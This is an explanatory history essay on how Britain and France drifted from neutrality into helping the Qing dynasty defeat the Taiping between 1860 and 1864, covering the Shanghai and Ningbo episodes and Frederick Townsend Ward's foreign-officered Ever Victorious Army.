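# Why Western powers helped the Qing dynasty defeat the Taiping Rebellion

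## Who were the Qing, the Taiping and the treaty powers in 1860?

The Taiping Rebellion was a civil war in China that lasted from 1851 to 1864. The Qing, a dynasty of Manchu emperors, had ruled the country since 1644. The Taiping rebels followed a religious visionary named Hong Xiuquan, made Nanjing their capital in 1853 and held much of the lower Yangzi valley, one of the richest parts of China. Britain and France first used troops to keep the Taiping out of Shanghai in 1860, while they were still at war with the Qing. In 1862 they joined the civil war on the dynasty's side, with small regular forces and Chinese units under foreign officers, the best known of which was the Ever Victorious Army. The Taiping state fell in 1864, and the Qing remained in power until 1912.

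The war is still usually called the Taiping Rebellion, though "rebellion" is a loaded word. Platt (2012), in *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom*, prefers "civil war" because "rebellion" implies that the Taiping were in the wrong from the start, and because they governed a large and populous territory for more than a decade.

### The dynasty and its armies

The Manchus came from north of the Great Wall and took China when the Ming dynasty collapsed. At the time of the conquest, there were about three Manchus for every thousand Chinese. They ruled through Chinese officials, whom they picked by examination in the Confucian classics, but kept themselves apart from the Chinese population. Most lived in walled garrison quarters inside the larger cities, spoke their own language and married among themselves. Because they were so few, they depended heavily on the emperor's prestige, which rested on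 the general belief that Heaven had chosen him. That prestige declined under Xianfeng, who came to the throne in 1850.

The emperor's regular forces were the Banners, hereditary troops who were mainly Manchu and Mongol, and the larger Green Standard army, which was Chinese. Platt attributes the decline of the Manchu garrisons to comfort, which led the men over the generations to stop training as riders and archers. When the Taiping broke into Nanjing in March 1853, some 20,000 Manchus lived in the garrison quarter. Platt writes that the men threw themselves to the ground and begged for pity, and that the rebels killed them and their families. The Green Standard army collapsed as the Taiping advanced on Shanghai in 1860. Orbach (2021) points out in *Foreign Military Adventurers in the Taiping Rebellion, 1860–1864* that this left the foreigners as the only serious force between the Taiping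 and the sea.

The dynasty could still win where it had a capable commander and time to prepare, so soft living can't be the whole explanation for its military weakness. Senggelinqin, a Mongol general of the Banners, walled in and flooded out a Taiping army that had marched to within about eighty miles of Beijing. In June 1859 his gunners at the Taku forts, which guarded the river route to the capital, drove back a British fleet and killed or wounded more than 400 British. But the dynasty could not win everywhere at once. By then it faced the Taiping on the Yangzi, bandit armies called the Nian in the north, a Muslim rising in the southwest and two European powers on the coast. The Taiping had also disrupted traffic on the Grand Canal, which carried southern grain to Beijing.

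### Hong Xiuquan's heavenly kingdom

Hong was a village schoolteacher from near Canton and a Hakka, a member of a southern minority whom longer-settled neighbours treated as intruders. His family was counting on him to pass the civil service examinations. After failing for the third time, in 1837, he took to his bed and had visions on and off for about forty days. In them, an old man with a golden beard gave him a sword for killing demons, and a middle-aged man whom he called his elder brother helped him use it. In 1843, the year he failed for the fourth time, he read a Christian tract he had kept since a missionary gave it to him in Canton. He took it to mean that the old man was God, the elder brother was Jesus, the demons were the idols in China's temples, and he himself was God's second son.

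Much of this story comes from a single witness with a stake in it, Hong's cousin Hong Rengan. He told it to Theodore Hamberg, a Swedish missionary in Hong Kong, who published it to win the rebels foreign sympathy and money. The details therefore deserve some caution.

The Society of God Worshippers grew slowly at first and had about 2,000 members in 1847, nearly all Hakka. Then, during an epidemic in 1850, crowds joined because they believed that prayer to Hong's God had cured them. Others joined for protection as Hakka villages fought their neighbours over land and water. The authorities sent soldiers to arrest the society's leaders, but the God Worshippers routed the soldiers. On 11 January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Taiping Tianguo, the Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace, with himself as Heavenly King.

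The Taiping programme went well beyond a change of dynasty. Gregory (1969), in *Great Britain and the Taipings*, describes it as a kind of agrarian-communist theocracy. The Taiping would divide the land among families by family size, and each family would hold its share in trust for the community. Whatever a family grew beyond its own food and next year's seed would go to a common treasury, which would redistribute it by communal need. The new faith would drive out Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist worship. The Taiping forbade opium. Until victory, the movement's inner following was to live in chastity, with men and women apart, though the leaders applied this rule loosely to themselves. The Taiping also intended to remove the Manchus, whom their preaching classed as demons.

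Historians disagree over whether religion or hostility to Manchu rule drew more people into the Taiping armies. Older Western accounts stressed religion. Platt gives more weight to the call to overthrow the Manchus as foreign rulers, because he doubts that conversion, even combined with conscription, could have raised forces in the hundreds of thousands. The two motives are hard to separate because Hong taught that killing Manchus was a religious duty.

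The Taiping fought their way from the far south to the Yangzi, took Wuchang in January 1853 and went down the river on captured boats, perhaps half a million strong. They took Nanjing on 19 March. They then sent an expedition north to take Beijing, but the Qing had destroyed it by early 1855. Several years of stalemate followed, during which the Taiping leaders fought among themselves. Yang Xiuqing, the Eastern King, was the most forceful of Hong's lieutenants and had begun to announce divine revelations of his own, which made him Hong's rival as a prophet as well as a commander. In September 1856 other Taiping leaders killed him and his followers in Nanjing. Shi Dakai, another of the original kings, later broke away. The generals who replaced them built up their own territories and made their own decisions, and according to Gregory, neither central control nor the early discipline ever fully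 recovered.

The Taiping began a partial recovery in 1859. Hong Rengan, who had spent the intervening years as a preacher's assistant with the London Missionary Society in Hong Kong, reached Nanjing in April, and his cousin soon made him Shield King and head of the administration. He wanted railways, banks, a postal service and foreign trade. Gregory counts him among China's first modernisers but doubts that he ever had much chance of carrying out these plans. Li Xiucheng, the Loyal King, led the military revival. In May 1860 Taiping armies broke the Qing siege of Nanjing, and on 2 June Li took Suzhou, a short march from Shanghai. He hoped to use Shanghai's customs revenue to buy steamships, which would let the Taiping control the Yangzi and cut the empire in half.

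### The Hunan Army and the end of the war

With the regular siege army gone, the dynasty's main force was an army it had not built and did not fully trust. In January 1853 the court had told Zeng Guofan, a Chinese official from a poor farming family, to organise militia in Hunan province. He turned them into what Platt calls a personal army. This army retook Wuchang in 1854, but it lost so badly at Jiujiang a few months later that Zeng tried to kill himself, and it suffered another heavy defeat in Anhui province in 1858. Orbach explains that the court was uneasy about such armies because they stood outside the Manchu-led command and shifted provincial power towards local Chinese elites. In June 1860, with little choice left, the court made Zeng acting governor-general of three provinces in the war zone.

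Zeng relied on slow sieges. One of his brothers surrounded Anqing, upriver from Nanjing, that same month and took it in September 1861. The siege of Nanjing began in May 1862 and lasted more than two years. Hong Xiuquan died inside the city on 1 June 1864, and the Hunan Army broke in on 19 July. Further east, from 1862, Zeng's student Li Hongzhang commanded a second provincial force, the Anhui Army, and governed Jiangsu, the province around Shanghai. The foreign officers came to deal with him more than with any other Chinese official.

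Nobody knows how many people died in the war. Platt puts the dead at twenty million or more from fighting, famine and disease together, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Heavenly ambitions and earthly ruin* gives more than 20 million. General histories commonly give ranges of 20 to 30 million, and some estimates are far higher. All of these estimates rest on comparing population figures from before and after the war, which cannot separate the dead from people who fled. Zhenjiang, a city near Nanjing, had more than 300,000 inhabitants before the war. British visitors in 1858 found a few hundred and could not tell what had happened to the rest. Twenty million is best read as a minimum, and how far the true number exceeds it is very uncertain.

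### What the treaties gave the foreigners

The foreign position in China rested on agreements that Britain had won by force, beginning with the Opium War of 1839–42. The Treaty of Nanjing of August 1842 opened Canton, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British residence and trade. It also ceded Hong Kong Island, required the Qing to pay 21 million dollars and promised a "fair and regular" tariff, which in practice was about five per cent. Supplementary agreements the next year exempted foreigners from Chinese law. Accounts often attribute this exemption to the treaty itself, but its English text has no such clause. Other powers obtained similar rights, and foreign officials came to administer parts of the ports.

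British merchants wanted more, and in 1856 the Qing arrest of the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese smuggling ship under a British flag, supplied a pretext for a second war, which France joined. In May 1858 an allied fleet took the Taku forts and sailed up to Tianjin, where the British envoy, Lord Elgin, got a new treaty within weeks. Its terms, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Tientsin*, covered most of what the merchants had asked for:

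- Britain could keep an envoy permanently in Beijing, on equal terms and without any humiliating ceremony.
- Five more places opened to trade, from Manchuria to Taiwan and Hainan.
- British consuls would try British subjects for crimes in China, under British law.
- Duties would stay near five per cent, and a single further payment of about 2.5 per cent would free goods from all inland charges.
- British ships could trade on the Yangzi, at Zhenjiang after a year and at up to three more ports, as far inland as Hankou, once peace returned to the valley.
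- Britain would share in any privilege that the Qing gave to another nation.

The Yangzi clause made a large part of the treaty's benefits depend on the end of the civil war, since the Taiping held long stretches of the river. The June treaty does not mention opium. Elgin and the Qing commissioners legalised the trade that November in the tariff rules ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement containing rules of trade*), at a duty of 30 taels of silver per picul (about 133 pounds). The same rules let the Qing employ British subjects to collect customs, which gave the service later known as the Maritime Customs a basis in treaty.

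France, the United States and Russia signed their own treaties at Tianjin. Xianfeng objected above all to the resident envoy, whose comings and goings would show his subjects that foreigners owed him no deference. When the British returned in 1859 to exchange the ratified copies in Beijing, Senggelinqin's guns stopped them at Taku. The allies came back in 1860 with a much larger force. The Convention of Beijing, which ended the war on 24 October, confirmed the envoy's right of residence, opened Tianjin to trade and ceded part of Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong. It also set an indemnity of eight million taels for Britain, and France obtained the same sum. The *Convention of Peking*, in "The World and Japan" Database, required the Qing to pay most of the British share quarterly from one-fifth of the customs revenue at the open ports, and allowed Britain to keep troops at Tianjin, Taku and Canton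 until the Qing had paid. The indemnity gave Britain a direct stake in the dynasty's ability to collect taxes.

### August 1860

Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, and Lord Russell, his foreign secretary, were responsible for British policy. The officials responsible in China were Frederick Bruce, Elgin's younger brother and the British minister there from 1860 to 1864, and Rear Admiral James Hope, who commanded the navy on the China station and had been wounded in the defeat at Taku. Prince Gong, the Xianfeng emperor's half-brother, negotiated for the Qing and signed the Convention of Beijing after the emperor had fled the capital.

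Britain's declared policy since 1853 was neutrality between the Qing and the Taiping. In May 1860, with Li Xiucheng's army approaching, Bruce decided that he could protect Shanghai "without playing any part in this civil contest". The Taiping had some reason to expect good treatment from Britain and France, because they were fighting the same government, allowed foreign trade and thought of Europeans as fellow Christians. In July Li had also written to promise that foreigners at Shanghai would not be harmed. On 19 August British and French troops attacked his forces outside the city. Three days later, far to the north, other British and French troops stormed the Taku forts on their way to Beijing. They occupied the capital in October and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Britain and France then made peace and left the dynasty on its throne, and within eighteen months they were fighting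 alongside the Qing against the Taiping.

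## How did Britain and France move from neutrality to fighting the Taiping?

Britain entered the war in small steps between 1860 and 1862. Officials and naval officers in China took most of them, and ministers in London approved them afterwards. A dispatch to London and its reply took three to four months, so a consul or admiral facing a Taiping army usually had to act before London could answer. The French generally fought beside the British and were sometimes more willing to start fighting.

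### An armed neutrality

Britain came close to joining the Qing side in 1853. As the Taiping neared Nanjing that February and March, Rutherford Alcock, the British consul at Shanghai, urged his superior, Sir George Bonham, to rescue the dynasty in return for access to the whole interior, an envoy in Beijing and legal opium. Bonham was the governor of Hong Kong and also managed British relations with China. He considered the idea for a couple of weeks, then went to Shanghai, and by 28 March he had decided against it because interference "could only prolong the struggle". The foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, drafted instructions for "a strict neutrality" on 7 May, three weeks before he learned of Bonham's decision.

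Bonham sailed to Nanjing in April to explain this neutrality to the Taiping leaders, and warned them that Britain would punish any injury to its subjects as it had punished the Qing ten years before. At Shanghai, the British intended to keep both sides out of the foreign settlement. The settlement was still Chinese territory, and Gregory finds no clear right in the treaties for Britain to hold it by force, but Britain could do so because it was stronger than either side.

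In response to a Taiping advance towards Suzhou in 1856, Clarendon went further and ordered his officials to warn the Taiping that Britain would defend the Chinese city of Shanghai as well as the settlement. This policy favoured the Qing, who held all the treaty ports and collected the customs there. But the order reached China after the danger had passed, and nobody acted on it. Bruce defended Shanghai four years later on his own authority, and neither he nor Russell seems to have known about the earlier order.

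### Shanghai in 1860

Bruce and the French minister decided together to protect Shanghai after Qing officials there asked for help. Li Xiucheng probably never understood that the allies meant to fight. On 18 August he wrote to the foreign ministers that he was coming, and promised to respect foreign churches and property that flew yellow flags. According to *British involvement with the Taiping rebellion 1860*, Bruce told his subordinates to ignore the letter. Instead he issued a general notice that British and French troops occupied the city and would treat any approaching force as hostile. Li later claimed that foreigners had invited him. During the fighting, the French set fire to a suburb outside the walls to deprive his men of cover.

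Bruce still tried to keep Britain out of the war after August 1860, although that month's events, taken alone, look like the start of a war on the Taiping. In December he told the consul at Ningbo, a smaller treaty port south of Shanghai, to protect British subjects there but not to defend the city. In January 1861 he sent Thomas Wade, his Chinese secretary, to open talks in Beijing, with orders "not to press the rebel question too much" and to treat the rebellion as something in which Britain could take no part. London also refused to let the Qing pay for the defence of Shanghai, in case they thought Britain had joined their side.

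### Hope's bargain at Nanjing

For most of 1861 the British tried to trade despite the civil war. In December 1860 the Qing had agreed to open the Yangzi without waiting for the peace that the treaty required, as long as they did not have to protect the ships. Shortly before leaving China, Elgin asked Hope to come to terms with the Taiping, who held long stretches of the river. Hope went upriver in February 1861 with ten ships, and left two of his largest behind partly so that the expedition would not look warlike.

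The Taiping agreed to let British vessels that held river passes travel through their territory and to let a British warship stay at Nanjing. If they attacked a river port, they would leave British subjects alone, and the British would stay out of the fighting. Less willingly, they promised to keep their troops two days' march, or about thirty miles, from Shanghai that year. In his report, Hope called them "an organized band of robbers" but wrote that Britain must deal with them as the "de facto government" of the districts they held.

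The bargain left open what the Qing could do in the ports. In July Russell told Bruce to negotiate the neutrality of all the treaty ports with both sides, so that the Taiping would not attack them and the Qing would not fight from them. Bruce thought this unworkable and made no serious attempt. The Qing drew customs revenue and foreign arms through Shanghai, and the Taiping could hardly leave the city alone while that continued. Bruce also held that Britain had no right to take the ports from the only government he was accredited to. The British therefore kept telling the Taiping to stay away from cities that their enemy was free to use. Gregory calls this virtually a denial of belligerent rights, and it is hard to reconcile with strict neutrality.

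By then Bruce wanted the Qing to win, but he also wanted something in return for Britain's help. In June 1861 he warned Hope against "partial collisions" with the Taiping. If fighting started by accident, he argued, Britain would lose the chance to make its aid "a matter of bargain" with the emperor. In August he told his brother that the problem "admits of no solution, except that of events".

### New river rules and a palace coup

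The first rules for trade on the Yangzi, issued in March 1861, allowed British ships to trade anywhere on the river as far as Hankou and banned only the carrying of arms. Some ships were soon trading at Taiping towns. In July Zeng Guofan complained that vessels under foreign flags were supplying the Taiping garrison he was besieging at Anqing. Prince Gong raised the matter with Bruce, and new rules followed in December. Above Zhenjiang, British ships could now trade only at Jiujiang and Hankou, both in Qing hands. Officials could inspect cargoes of war supplies, which included timber, oil, hemp and iron. British merchants protested that this took away a treaty right. Bruce answered that the treaty gave them no right to trade on the river until the war was over, and that the Qing could reasonably refuse to let the trade feed their enemies. From then on, Britain's open policy was to keep the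 Taiping from profiting from the river trade.

Meanwhile, the government in Beijing had changed hands. The Xianfeng emperor died in August 1861 at Rehe, his retreat beyond the Great Wall. He had never agreed to receive the foreign envoys. His heir was five years old, and a council of officials hostile to foreigners was to rule for him. When the court returned to Beijing that autumn, the boy's mother, Cixi, and Prince Gong overthrew the council. Among other things, their decree blamed the council's members for the seizure of the allied negotiators in 1860.

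The coup delighted Bruce, who told Russell that nothing so favourable had yet happened in Britain's relations with China and privately called it "a real ratification of the treaty". The following March a junior minister, Austen Henry Layard, cited the "very great change" in Beijing to defend intervention in the House of Commons. Gregory thinks they misread the coup, because it was a fight over power more than principle and Cixi's victory was not a clear win for reform. By January 1862 Bruce himself was complaining of a government "too enervated to act and too proud to beg assistance openly". The coup mattered because it made the Qing look like a possible partner shortly before the arrangement with the Taiping broke down.

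### Hope's ultimatum and the thirty-mile radius

Hope returned to Nanjing at the end of December 1861. The Taiping had captured Ningbo earlier that month, although their commanders near the city had promised to leave it alone for the year. Hope demanded that they not attack any treaty port they did not already hold, but he offered no guarantee in return that the Qing would stop using the ports as bases. His interpreter, Harry Parkes, wrote in some perplexity that "nothing less than hostilities" seemed to await the Taiping unless they did as they were told. Edmund Hammond, the senior official at the Foreign Office, noted that Hope was going beyond his instructions. Palmerston supported Hope, writing that the rebels were "Revolters not only against the Emperor, but against all laws human and Divine" and that it was right to keep them out.

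The Taiping refused. They pointed out that their promise about Shanghai had covered only 1861, and made clear that they meant to advance on the city. Parkes disputed this reading, but it matches the terms Hope had reported. Later charges that the Taiping broke their word over Shanghai are therefore weak, though the charge that they broke it over Ningbo is sound. Hope told them to expect "not merely a repulse, as on a former occasion", but worse.

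In mid-January 1862 a large army under Li Xiucheng overran the country around Shanghai, including Wusong and Gaoqiao, which controlled the approach from the Yangzi. The army did not storm the city, and Hope believed Li meant to starve it. Refugees had crowded into Shanghai, and its defenders had about 1,500 European troops, marines and volunteers. The consul, Walter Medhurst, argued in February that the British had to clear the Taiping from a belt of country around the city to keep food coming in, and that they could do this and remain strictly neutral. On 21 February Hope's sailors joined the French and a Chinese force led by the American Frederick Townsend Ward in attacking the Taiping outside Shanghai.

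Hope then proposed to clear the Taiping from the area inside a ring of towns about thirty miles from Shanghai, partly because he thought mobile columns supporting Chinese garrisons would need fewer men than defending the city's four and a half miles of walls. Bruce judged the plan "within the scope of the intentions of the Government", provided that the Qing garrisoned the towns. British, French and Chinese troops began the campaign at the end of April and took towns quickly, but the Qing garrisons lost them again. By early June the position was much the same as before the campaign. General Charles Staveley, who commanded the British troops, refused to try again in the summer heat. The allies cleared the area in October, by which time Hong Xiuquan had called Li back to defend Nanjing.

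### The test at Ningbo

Britain had quietly helped the Qing prepare to defend Ningbo before the Taiping arrived. In May 1861 Hope sent Captain Roderick Dew to strengthen the city's defences, and the British mounted guns on the walls and trained Qing soldiers to use them. As the Taiping advanced, British, French and American representatives went out to meet their two commanders and declared neutrality. The garrison barely fought when the attack came in December. *The Taipings at Ningpo* (Uhalley, 1971) quotes Hope's complaint that the British had done everything for the defenders "except the use of force".

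Bruce decided to treat the occupation as an experiment. He asked the consul, Frederick Harvey, whether the Taiping tried to govern and encouraged trade, whether soldiers obeyed their leaders, and whether the wealthier residents returned to their businesses. Bruce wanted to know if the Taiping understood that a government needs a living economy, or if they treated the city "as an orange to be squeezed dry and then thrown away". These were sensible questions, but Harvey was a bad choice to answer them. He reported in March 1862 that after three months the Taiping had taken "not one single step" towards good government. He called the rebellion, as a political movement, the greatest delusion the world had seen, and wrote that the experiment had brought "exactly what was expected".

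Uhalley criticizes that dispatch in detail. Harvey kept insisting that he was unbiased, and admitted that the Taiping chiefs had treated him courteously and dealt with him more honestly than Qing officials had. But he then wrote that they had "a fume of blood and a look of carnage about them". A trade report less than a month earlier had described the city completely differently. British officials had also persuaded the British missionaries to leave Ningbo, which removed many of the people who might have contradicted the consul. An official, almost certainly Harvey, later wrote that he had used his position to work at "weakening and undermining" the Taiping.

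Gregory, who is far less sympathetic to the Taiping, agrees that Harvey was prejudiced. He adds that the test could hardly be fair unless the Taiping had time to settle in without the threat of a counter-attack. They had five months, with Qing forces nearby throughout. The evidence on trade is mixed. Uhalley concludes that the Taiping promoted it and treated foreigners well, while Gregory notes that business at Ningbo slumped under the occupation. Both can be true, because the port's richer inhabitants had fled and its new rulers expected an attack. Bruce's superiors still accepted Harvey's answer as final.

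The quarrel that ended the occupation began over the foreign settlement across the river. The foreign consuls had marked out its boundaries soon after the Taiping arrived, apparently without asking either Chinese side, and the Taiping would not give up their claim to authority there. The Taiping also strengthened the battery on the city wall facing the settlement, and stray musket shots endangered foreign ships and residents. Dew came to settle the matter in late April, and the Taiping general Huang gave him a conciliatory answer. Dew replied that he would not insist on demolishing the battery, and that "no breach of friendly relations shall emanate from our side".

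Within two weeks he had stormed the city. Before the attack, the chief Qing official for Ningbo had been planning to retake it with a fleet that belonged mostly to Apak, a pirate who had changed sides, and had asked the British and French navies for support. Harvey called the request "an extraordinary coincidence" and, as Uhalley reports, much too good an opportunity to lose. The British and French commanders then warned the Taiping that they would "maintain a perfect neutrality" but would bombard the city if the Taiping fired on the advancing Qing fleet from the wall opposite the settlement. The fleet's route lay past that wall, so the Taiping could not defend themselves there without giving the allies a reason to attack.

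Firing began at about ten in the morning on 10 May. Dew blamed the Taiping for starting it, but Uhalley doubts this and thinks Dew either "jumped to the conclusion or feigned to believe" it. Two British ships and one French ship shelled the walls, pausing at noon for a meal, and storming parties went in during the afternoon. By five o'clock resistance had ended, and Qing soldiers, who had done almost nothing to capture the city, were landing to take it over. In his dispatch, printed in The London Gazette that July, Dew explained that the shelling had had little effect and that the safety of the settlement "rested on the capture of the city". He also described Chinese crowds on the river bank cheering the fall of their "hated oppressors", though he had a strong motive to report such support.

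Uhalley's case that the quarrel was a pretext is strong, and it doesn't depend on who fired first. Uhalley points out that Dew could have moved his ships out of the line of fire, and the allied warning was plainly one-sided. Uhalley also takes from a contemporary critic the larger charge that Hope had "resolved on the recapture of the place by fair means or foul", but the evidence for this is thinner. The critic thought the real motive was to keep the port's customs revenue and arms supply out of Taiping hands. These were good reasons to want Ningbo back, but they don't show what Hope ordered.

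### How the French differed

The French wanted to push the Taiping back from Shanghai a year before the British did. In January 1861 they proposed that allied troops clear the Taiping from a radius of 12 to 15 miles around the port. Thomas Taylor Meadows, then acting British consul and the Taiping's most persistent defender in the consular service, refused to co-operate, and the Foreign Office backed him. In 1862 the British planned a similar but larger clearance.

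That same winter the French vaguely offered the Qing help against the rebels, and Russia offered naval support. Wade warned Prince Gong against accepting direct foreign aid. He said that any foreign power, including Britain, might keep territory it recaptured, and gave India as an example. Prince Gong and his colleagues told the throne that the French were crafty and covetous, and advised buying foreign arms and ships instead of borrowing foreign troops.

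After the capture of Ningbo, the allies cleared a thirty-mile radius there too. British ships helped at first, but the French came to provide most of the foreign assistance in the area. French policy also aimed to advance Christianity in China, a goal Bruce wanted to keep well apart from British diplomacy. Gregory writes about British policy and describes French decisions largely as British officials saw them, so his account is a better source for French actions than for the reasons behind them.

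### Plan or drift?

Many historians have seen these events as deliberate policy. In their view, the powers got the treaties they wanted from the Qing in 1860 and promptly set out to save the government that had signed them. Gregory wrote in an earlier article, *British Intervention Against the Taiping Rebellion* (1959), that nearly every account said this. Marxist historians in China, such as Luo Ergang, went further, arguing that British neutrality had been false from the start.

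In February 1859, when Bruce asked what he should tell the Qing about the rebels, Lord Malmesbury, then foreign secretary, pencilled beside the question that Britain ought to help "and drive them out of Nankin". But the instructions he sent told Bruce not to encourage any hope of material aid, because London knew too little about the rebellion to judge whether helping would do more harm than good.

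Britain's military withdrawals suggest that it was not preparing to fight the Taiping. It had about 21,000 soldiers in China during 1860, sent 10,000 of them away as soon as the Qing ratified the treaty, and had only about 6,000 left by the end of 1861. The naval squadron shrank from 66 ships to 38 in the year to March 1862. Senior British officials also did not all favour the Qing. Elgin, who had forced the treaty on them, wrote in December 1860 that he saw more of a future on the rebel side, "bad as they both are".

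Gregory argues instead that Britain "stumbled into action". Hope and the officers around him committed the government before it had decided anything, and the dates for 1862 support his argument.

| Action in China | London's response |
|---|---|
| Late December 1861: Hope threatens to defend all the treaty ports not in Taiping hands | Early March 1862: orders the navy to defend them |
| 21 February 1862: Hope attacks the Taiping outside Shanghai | 6 May: allows action up to 15 or 20 miles out |
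| End of April: the thirty-mile campaign begins | 10 July: allows action up to thirty miles out |
| 10 May: Dew storms Ningbo | 7 July: Russell writes that the Qing ought to recover the city; 22 July: he approves its capture by British forces |

Britain is better described as drifting into the war, though it was less likely to have drifted to the Taiping side. London let every one of these steps stand. In February 1862 Hope was confident that he was only anticipating the government's wishes, and he was right. Nobody in London had planned the war, but ministers had long preferred the Qing to the disorder they expected from a Taiping victory, and an officer who attacked the Taiping was unlikely to be reprimanded. Uhalley's evidence from Ningbo fits this account quite well, because the officials it shows deliberately manoeuvring to get what they wanted were local officials, not ministers in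 London.

Gregory doubts that British forces would have fought the Taiping directly without the second threat to Shanghai. Zeng Guofan had partly caused that threat. By the end of 1861, his armies had driven the Taiping out of their main base in Anhui, which pushed them back towards the coast and the treaty ports.

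## What were the foreign-officered armies, and who commanded them?

The first foreigners to fight the Taiping around Shanghai were private adventurers. Qing officials and Chinese merchants in the city hired them in June 1860, two months before British and French troops fired on Li Xiucheng's army. An American, Frederick Townsend Ward, commanded them. His force broke up twice and re-formed each time under a new name. Orbach divides its history into three stages: the Foreign Arms Corps of 1860, which the British condemned but did little about; the Shanghai Foreign Legion of 1861, which they broke up; and the Ever Victorious Army of 1862, which they fought beside.

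### The Foreign Arms Corps of 1860

Ward came from Salem, Massachusetts, and his partner, Henry Andrea Burgevine, came from North Carolina. Both had been turned down by West Point, the American military academy, and had fought in the Crimean War. Ward had also served under William Walker, an American who tried to set up a private empire in Nicaragua. Ward and Burgevine landed at Shanghai in 1859 and worked for a few months guarding merchant ships against pirates on the Yangzi.

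Their employers were Wu Xu, a senior Qing official in Shanghai, and Yang Fang, an official and successful businessman. Bruce had promised to protect Shanghai, but it was unclear how much of the city and its surroundings his promise covered, and Wu and Yang wanted soldiers of their own. They could hardly ask the Qing court for permission to hire foreigners while it was at war with Britain and France. Their superior, Xue Huan, would not even forward a petition for foreign help because he expected the court to reject it. Yang therefore raised the money from other Chinese merchants, and the officials passed the force off as the merchants' private venture. An American trader, Charles Hill, supplied arms and leased the force a steamship, but he was not paid until 1885.

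The contract gave the men regular wages and a bonus for each walled town they captured. They could also loot freely, which promised more than the wages did. Some had deserted from the Royal Navy because Ward paid far better. In early July he sent his recruits against Songjiang, a walled town southwest of Shanghai. Most of them arrived drunk, and the Taiping guards drove them off with musket fire. Ward dismissed most of the Westerners, hired Filipinos living in Shanghai, and took the town on 16 July. Charles Gordon, a British engineer officer who later commanded the force, wrote in notes printed in *Gordon's Campaign in China* (1900) that about a hundred men seized a gate at dusk and held it until Qing troops arrived in the morning.

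The victory pleased Wu, who wanted the Taiping gone, but it also worried him because he did not want an American ruling a Chinese town in their place. He told Ward that Songjiang was an exception and that in future he must hand captured towns over to the Green Standard army.

Ward's next target was Qingpu, another walled town to the north, where a British sailor named Savage was helping the defenders. The first attack, in early August, failed with heavy losses, and a bullet through the jaw left Ward with a speech impediment. He gave his orders in writing, hired about a hundred more men, mostly Greeks and Italians, and had his officers attack again on 9 August. Li Xiucheng arrived with at least 10,000 troops, outflanked the attackers and captured their guns, boats and ammunition. Wu disbanded the corps in late September.

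Meadows, the British consul, had denounced the corps for "mercenary ruffianism" and threatened to have British recruits punished as murderers. In practice, these recruits risked a fine, expulsion from Shanghai or a short prison term. Meadows had no power to arrest the Americans Ward and Burgevine or their Filipino aide, Vincente Macanaya, who was a Spanish subject. Orbach thinks the British also tolerated the corps because it was useful against the Taiping.

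### The Foreign Legion of 1861

The force stopped being useful when Hope made his bargain at Nanjing in early 1861. The Taiping were now keeping away from Shanghai, so a force that attacked their towns and lured sailors off British ships could only cause trouble. Ward reappeared in Shanghai that winter and recruited 82 foreigners from its bars. His agents found sailors who had quarrelled with their captains, got them drunk, and took them to the Legion's headquarters in Songjiang before they sobered up.

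Hope's men arrested Ward in late April. The day before, he and Burgevine had renounced their American citizenship and applied to become Qing subjects, and Ward had arranged a sham marriage to a Chinese woman. Wu told the British that Ward was now Chinese. The court had not yet approved the application, but the British did not want a quarrel with the local authorities, so they handed him over, and the authorities released him at once. A few weeks later the British arrested him again, this time with no legal basis, and he escaped by jumping from their ship into a boat that his officers had brought alongside.

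Burgevine led 70 Europeans against Qingpu, partly because his employers needed a captured town to justify the expense. The Qing troops meant to join him never came, many of his own men deserted or turned up drunk, and 23 of the 70 died. The British then hunted down and tried their own subjects in the Legion, and it ceased to exist as a military force.

### The Ever Victorious Army under Ward

Ward's third force had Chinese soldiers. He and his employers had assumed that Chinese troops fought less well than foreigners, but he and Burgevine began drilling Chinese recruits in September 1861, according to Vetch's introduction to *Gordon's Campaign in China*. When Ward met Hope, probably in January 1862, he offered to train thousands of them in Western tactics and stop employing deserters in return for the British fleet's support near Shanghai. Hope, whose deal with the Taiping was breaking down,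 agreed.

Bruce accepted the arrangement on two conditions. British troops could go with Ward only within thirty miles of Shanghai, and regular Qing troops had to garrison every town Ward and the British took. Bruce hoped Ward's force would become the core of a Western-trained Chinese army, which would strengthen the dynasty, protect British trade and spread British influence.

Vetch puts Ward's force at just over a thousand men in January 1862, and Gordon writes that it eventually grew to between 6,000 and 7,000 under Ward. Foreigners of many nationalities served as officers, and the soldiers carried Tower muskets, an old British infantry weapon. After Ward's victory near Gaoqiao that February, the Qing made him a third-grade mandarin and Burgevine a fourth-grade one. *Employment of Foreign Military Talent* describes Ward as the first Westerner to hold high military rank in the dynasty's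 new circumstances. In March the court named his troops the Ever Victorious Army.

Ward's men soon suffered setbacks. In April, Hope and 500 of them pursued a retreating Taiping force and ran into a line of stockades, where 70 men died and Hope was wounded. In May the British and French captured Qingpu and left Ward's men to hold it, but Li Xiucheng surrounded the town. The allies had to return in June to evacuate the garrison, and the Taiping reoccupied the town. Ward breached the walls and stormed Qingpu in August, after three failed attempts by his earlier forces.

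Ward also became rich. In March he had married Yang Fang's daughter, Yang Changmei, and he and his father-in-law invested in the government's salt monopoly and other ventures. Some of the force's steamers carried goods for private profit, and Ward told his brother that one should earn him 4,000 to 5,000 taels a month. Orbach considers much of this business corrupt and thinks Wu almost certainly took a large share. Yet the merchants who financed the army often paid late. Ward was fatally wounded at Cixi, near Ningbo, in September 1862, and said before he died that Wu and Yang still owed him large sums.

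### An arrangement that each side could disown

Orbach thinks the adventurers mattered more politically than militarily. Everyone involved wanted foreign help against the Taiping, but nobody could openly arrange it. Ward gave them a way to get that help and deny responsibility for it.

The Xianfeng emperor would not employ Westerners because he thought they would ask for concessions. But some Chinese historians believe he knew of the scheme in Shanghai and tolerated it as long as it stayed private. After the coup of 1861, Prince Gong and his allies argued that earlier dynasties had used barbarians to put down rebels. Since Ward had asked to become a Qing subject, Beijing could treat him as its own officer, which made him easier to accept than foreign troops under foreign command. Ward's main advantage for Britain was that he was not British, so if he fought beyond the thirty-mile radius,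 he was unlikely to draw Britain into open war there. Hope could also tell his superiors that he was working with a legitimate Qing officer, although Hope's own sailors had arrested Ward a year earlier.

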